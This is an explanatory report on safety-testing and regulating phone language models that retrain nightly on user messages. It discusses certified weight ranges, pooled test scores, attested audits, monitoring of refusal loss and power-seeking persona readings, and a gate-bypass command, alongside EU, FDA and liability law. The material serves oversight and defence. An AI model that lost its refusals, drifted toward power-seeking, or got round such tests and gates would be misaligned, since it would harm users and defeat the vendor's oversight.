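Inspecting the weights can provide a guarantee that questions can't. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) calculate a safe range for every weight. Any combination of weights within those ranges meets a chosen standard, such as 90% accuracy on an earlier task. Training can then use any data and any method, as long as the software moves any weight that leaves its range back to the nearest limit. If the range is 0.4 to 0.6 and training produces 0.7, the weight becomes 0.6.

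The software finds the ranges by passing intervals through the network instead of single numbers. At each layer, it calculates the lowest and highest values that any permitted weights could produce. If the worst possible output is good enough, all weights within the ranges are safe. The software widens the ranges as far as it can, because wider ranges leave more room to learn.

The guarantee is statistical, since the software can check only a sample of inputs. For a score between 0 and 1 and a random sample of 1,000 inputs, the safety margin at 95% confidence is:

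√(ln 20 / 2,000) ≈ 0.039

To guarantee 90% accuracy on similar inputs, the worst-case accuracy on the sample must therefore be at least 93.9%. The sample must be drawn independently from the kind of inputs the model will face, which is hard to arrange for harmful requests that people haven't thought of yet. The standard method also assumes that the network's activation functions never fall as their input rises. Many current language models use functions that dip slightly, though Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say this assumption can be relaxed.

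Scale is the bigger obstacle. The method worked on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. With larger image models and language models, the researchers froze nearly all of the model and certified only the final part. In the language tests, they trained one layer to classify hate speech or sentiment, not to write replies. The intervals get wider and less informative with each layer, so in a deep network there may be little room to change the early layers. A personal adapter usually changes matrices in every layer, and a version of this method that could certify one would be a major advance.

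Repeated updates can leave less room for learning, because each new task adds its own safe region and later weights must stay inside all of them. A phone could avoid some of this by certifying only that the model meets the vendor's safety standard, and letting what the model learned about the user's older habits change.

### What a vendor can learn without the messages

A vendor can pool test scores from many phones. In the Gboard study, Wang and colleagues collected only accuracy figures, from more than 500,000 devices. The best settings raised average accuracy from 16.6% to 19.0%. Histograms of the changes showed that another setting made the keyboard worse for many users. In a further comparison of two settings, the one with the lower average gain gave 39% of users a substantial improvement, while the other did so for 29%. *Federated Evaluation and Tuning for On-Device Personalization*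 (2021) describes a similar system that Apple built for speech recognition, partly because each device had so little test data.

Pooling is good at finding faults that affect everyone. If a million phones each asked 20 questions from a large bank, the vendor would have 20 million answers and could detect a tiny fall in refusals after a change to the training recipe. But the average would hide a rare but severe failure. If one adapter in 10,000 went from refusing 98% of harmful requests to refusing none, the average would fall by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. Phones should therefore also report whether their own score is below a set limit. The vendor would then see about 100 failures, and differential privacy with ε = 1 would typically change that count by only a few.

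Google is building systems that could collect these reports. *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* (Gascón and Raykova, 2026) describes one in which each phone sends a single encrypted message and the server can decrypt only the noisy total. One of its intended uses is detecting drift in on-device models. Its first announced use is for Android's SafetyCore, which helps protect users from unwanted content.

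Fixed questions can't show how an adapter behaves in real conversations. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system in which a language model on protected servers reads transcripts from consenting users of Google's Recorder app. The model sorts them by topic, and Google receives only noisy totals. The same system could grade summaries written by an on-device model. According to Google's slides for a 2026 USENIX conference, the current limit is around 100,000 inputs per batch, with a judge model of 4 billion weights. The drawback is that users' text leaves their phones, though no person can read it.

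Phones could also report readings of the adapter's internal state, using directions like the persona vectors described earlier. Kaplan took such readings on 115 fixed prompts. The model doesn't have to write answers, so the readings need no judge and should be quick. At 75% harmful data, Qwen's power-seeking reading had moved 71% of the way to its value at 100%, while its answers with reasoning on still looked normal. But training on correct advice also moved that reading, by about twice as much as the harmful content added. A large movement therefore shows only that the adapter has changed, which doesn't mean it has become dangerous. The vendor could at least use pooled readings to learn how far ordinary personal training moves them.

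All these reports depend on the phone running the test as specified and reporting the true result. Secure hardware can provide proof that a test was run properly. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which an auditor sends encrypted test questions to a protected server program and the model's owner sends encrypted weights. Neither sees the other's material. The program runs the test, and the hardware signs a record that ties the score to fingerprints of the weights and questions used. A user can later check that the model answering them is the one that was tested.

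The prototype ran a Llama model with 8 billion weights at 1.84 tokens per second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary server GPU ran at 202 tokens per second and cost $0.12 for the same number of tokens. If the plumber's adapter had to write 585 answers of 50 tokens each, the secure test would take 4.4 hours and cost $1.70 a night. Schnabl and colleagues expect protected GPUs to greatly reduce the extra cost. But each proof covers only one set of weights, so every nightly update needs a new proof. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists models that change faster than auditors can test them as an unsolved problem for such schemes. Users must also trust the hardware's maker, and a signed score is of little use if the test is bad.

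Pooled scores look like the best place to start for nightly updates because they require few resources and nothing from the user's messages. A vendor could reserve signed tests for its training recipe and a random sample of volunteers' adapters.

### Who judges a failure?

The phone needs a judge to decide whether each answer counts as a refusal. The adapter shouldn't grade itself, because training may also have changed how it grades. The phone could use the base model with the adapter switched off, or a small classifier from the vendor. Either judge will make mistakes, but Kaplan points out that its consistent errors largely cancel out when it grades both versions. In that study, the judge caused only 2 to 16% of the random variation, so adding questions would help more than improving the judge. The check will still miss any change that the judge can't recognise at all.

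The phone can act on the test result without human approval. If the new adapter is worse, the phone keeps the old one. If the evidence is unclear, it can run more test questions or wait another night. A person is needed when the same adapter keeps failing. The owner could then choose to send the vendor the adapter's failed answers to the vendor's own test questions. Those answers might still contain personal details that the adapter had memorised, so the owner should see them first.

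The owner may want to use the rejected adapter anyway, perhaps because it writes better replies. If it failed a style or skill test, that should be the owner's choice. If it failed a safety test, the vendor could block the switch in its own app, but it can't fully control software on a device someone else owns. asaptf's library has a manual command, intended for tools and testing, that bypasses its gate.

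If the owner overrides a failure, the phone should keep comparing later adapters with the last version that passed. Otherwise the rejected adapter becomes the standard, and any adapter that is no worse than the rejected one will pass the next night's test.

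## Who is responsible for a model that has changed since its release?

Often nobody is clearly responsible. The European Union's strictest rules on AI systems that keep learning don't take effect until December 2027, and they cover only high-risk uses, which exclude most phone assistants. US medical regulators have a workable way to approve future changes in advance, but only for medical devices. Data protection law applies to training on personal data, though it is unclear how well training on a phone could comply.

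Suppose the model on the plumber's phone has trained on her replies every night for eight months. When the vendor tested the base model before release, its replies advised anyone whose carbon monoxide alarm was sounding to get out and call for help. Since then, the adapter has made the replies brief and reassuring. A customer writes that his alarm keeps going off. The phone drafts "Probably the battery, see you Tuesday at nine", the plumber sends it between jobs without reading it properly, and the customer ends up in hospital.

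### What the EU requires of systems that keep learning

The EU's AI Act puts most duties on the provider, the company that develops an AI system or model and markets it under its own name. The duties are heaviest for high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk uses. A system can also be high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

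Drafting messages to customers is not one of the listed uses, and a drafting assistant is unlikely to be a safety component. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, excludes systems that serve only non-safety purposes such as user assistance or convenience. It makes an exception for systems whose failure would endanger health, and the plumber's customer might think that covers his case. But the product must also need an outside safety assessment, and an assessment that covers only risks such as radio interference doesn't count, which probably rules out phones.

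The high-risk rules would suit nightly retraining quite well if they applied. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A phone model that trains on its own drafts has such a loop. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) adds that these loops can shift the data a model receives away from the data it was trained on.

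A model can also lose its refusals without a feedback loop, by training on replies the user wrote herself. The same article opens with a broader requirement that high-risk systems perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Providers must also monitor high-risk systems after release, partly because some keep learning (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

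Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must assess whether it meets the Act's requirements, and any "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Because a full assessment can't be repeated every night, *Article 43* makes an exception for systems that keep learning. A change is not a substantial modification if the provider planned it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. For most of the listed uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it approves its own plan.

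These rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The EU postponed them partly because the technical standards were late.

The plumber could also turn her assistant into a high-risk system, for example by using it to rank applicants for an apprenticeship. Under Article 25 of the Act, someone who changes a system's purpose in this way can become its provider. The original vendor must then share its documentation and give her technical access, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should change its system into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could be enough to exempt the vendor, which would leave the plumber to meet duties designed for a software company without the vendor's help.

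### Does retraining create a new provider?

The Act's duties for general-purpose models already apply, whether or not a system is high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. Training a model with a billion weights typically takes about that many, so a phone model with 3 billion probably qualifies.

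Its provider must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since August 2026, but providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must also evaluate the most capable models for serious risks. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, far more than a small phone model is likely to need.

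Somebody else who modifies the model becomes a provider only if the change is significant. As a rule of thumb, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original. If the modifier can't find out or estimate that figure, the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model is a third of 10²³. The plumber's nightly update takes about 720 trillion operations, so she would reach the threshold in:

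(10²³ / 3) / (7.2 × 10¹⁴ × 365) ≈ 127,000 years

The amount of computation is a poor measure of safety, since training on as few as 100 harmless examples can remove most of a model's refusals. It is also unclear how to count many small changes. If 46 million people used the same app, one night's training across all their phones would pass the threshold, although each phone would have changed only its own copy.

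The vendor's position is slightly clearer. The Commission treats any later development by the provider or on its behalf as part of the same model's life, and expects the provider to keep the documentation up to date. A vendor that writes the training software and schedules it every night is arguably still developing its model. But the Commission would judge each case separately, and control of the weights may be an important factor. The plumber owns the phone, but the vendor's software controls which adapter it loads. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final answer.

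### Approving the changes before they happen

A medical device manufacturer normally needs permission from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for any change that could significantly affect safety. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the device, so the manufacturer can make those changes without asking again. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes three parts of such a plan, which also appear in the FDA's 2025 version. The last column below is an invented example for the plumber's phone.

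| Part of the plan | What it contains | What a phone vendor might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The planned changes and the performance they should achieve | The adapter may change the length, tone and format of drafts, but not safety advice |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will handle data, retrain, test and release each update, with pass marks set in advance | Train on edited replies, test on emergency messages and harmful requests, and keep the old adapter if the new one fails |
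| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks, and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks | Drafts save time but could miss an emergency, so any message about carbon monoxide triggers a fixed warning |

A plan can cover changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA calls "continuous learning". It can also cover changes that differ between devices, for example to suit one clinic or patient, if the manufacturer describes them in advance.

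Changes that adapt a model to one patient are harder to validate. The FDA recommends test data that the manufacturer has never used in training, that represents the intended patients and that generally comes from other sites, but one patient's records can't represent everyone. The manufacturer would probably have to test the training method on many patients first, then check each personal version against fixed pass marks. A phone vendor could similarly combine trials on sample users with the nightly acceptance test.

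The FDA's rules also guard against gradual decline. A company can get some new devices cleared by showing that each is equivalent to an older device. If the older device had a change plan, the company must compare its new device with the version that existed before any changes under that plan. Comparing each night's adapter with the model the vendor shipped guards against gradual decline in the same way.

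This approach works best for a product with a defined purpose, because the manufacturer and the regulator can agree on what counts as working. A phone assistant might draft an invoice, a love letter and a reply about a gas alarm within an hour, and nobody could set pass marks for everything it does. A vendor could still set them for the most dangerous situations, but this would be voluntary, since the FDA regulates software for purposes such as diagnosis and treatment, not general assistants.

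### Other people's messages in the weights

The 2026 amendments leave the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in force. Its main duties fall on the "controller", the person or company that decides why and how to use personal data. The GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, so a man whose phone trains on messages from friends is probably exempt. The plumber runs a business, so she is probably a controller of her customers' data. She would need a legal basis for training on their messages and would normally have to tell them she was doing so.

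The vendor may be a controller too, even if no message leaves the phone, because it decided that the phone should train on messages and how it should do so. In a 2018 case about a Facebook fan page, the Court of Justice ruled that joint controllers don't all need access to the data. But a company that sells a spreadsheet program doesn't usually become the controller of whatever its customers type into it. Nightly training looks closer to the Facebook case if the vendor designs it and switches it on by default, and closer to the spreadsheet if the user chooses the data and starts the training.

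The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said in a December 2024 opinion that a model is anonymous only if the chance of getting personal data out of it is insignificant, whether through a deliberate attack or ordinary questions. Its examples of models that do contain personal data include one fine-tuned to mimic a person's voice. A per-user adapter that imitates its owner's writing is similar. It also contains her customers' data if it has memorised any, for example if it can complete "the alarm code at number 12 is".

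A customer can ask the plumber to erase his data, and she normally has a month to respond, with exceptions such as records she needs for tax or a legal claim. Deleting his messages wouldn't change the adapter. Restarting training from the clean base model every month would roughly meet the deadline, as long as the phone also removed his messages from its replay data.

Regulators can order the deletion of an unlawfully trained model. That would be a severe penalty for a company with one large model, but a mild one on a phone, which would still have its base model. These rules may change. A separate EU measure would amend the GDPR, and in July 2026 the law firm Garrigues described it as awaiting final approval.

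### Who compensates the customer?

Even if a vendor complies with all these rules, its product could injure a customer, who would then need compensation. Liability for that injury falls under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, rather than the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, and makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defects even if they weren't careless. Courts must take into account a product's ability to keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can't avoid liability just because a defect appeared after release, if the cause was software or an update within its control.

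The new directive doesn't cover the plumber's phone, which is too old. Under the 1985 rules, the vendor could argue that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the phone on the market. That defence is strong for a model that passed its tests and then changed over eight months.

Even under the new directive, a court might not regard bad advice as a product defect. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court decided that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The plumber's customer was also harmed by words, but faulty software produced them, so a court could reasonably rule either way.

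He would have trouble proving his case too. The adapter that wrote the draft was on someone else's phone, and another adapter may have replaced it that night. The new directive allows courts to order companies to disclose evidence, but that is no help if the phone has deleted the adapter. Phones should record which adapter wrote each draft and keep old versions for a limited time. Keeping old versions conflicts with the case for deleting personal data quickly, although the GDPR makes an exception for data needed in legal claims.

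### Should the vendor or the user answer for it?

The main argument for holding the vendor responsible is that it has the most control. It chose the base model, the training method and the tests, and it can test the retraining on thousands of sample histories. The plumber may receive one message a year about a carbon monoxide alarm, so she has little chance of noticing that her phone has become worse at handling them. The vendor can also spread the cost of rare injuries across millions of customers.

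One argument against making the vendor fully liable is that it can't see the training data. A user could fill a phone with dangerous advice and then blame the company for the result. Full liability might also lead vendors to upload users' messages for inspection, or to abandon personal training.

The argument for holding the user responsible is strong in the plumber's case. She is a professional, she had the chance to read the draft, and she sent it in her own name. Her customer relied on her knowledge of boilers, and probably neither knew nor cared that a phone had written the reply. The argument is much weaker when someone with no training asks the phone about their own alarm, or when the phone answers a customer before the plumber can check the reply.

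A fair rule would hold each side responsible for what it controls. The vendor should answer for its training method, its tests and the ordinary behaviour of any adapter that passes them. The user should answer for messages she chooses to send, deliberately training on harmful material, and using an adapter after a safety test has rejected it. The customer would then have a claim against both, because the vendor's test missed a dangerous change and the plumber didn't properly read a message about carbon monoxide. If an adapter passed a good test and its user took reasonable care, the vendor should still pay, since only the vendor can improve the test for everyone else.
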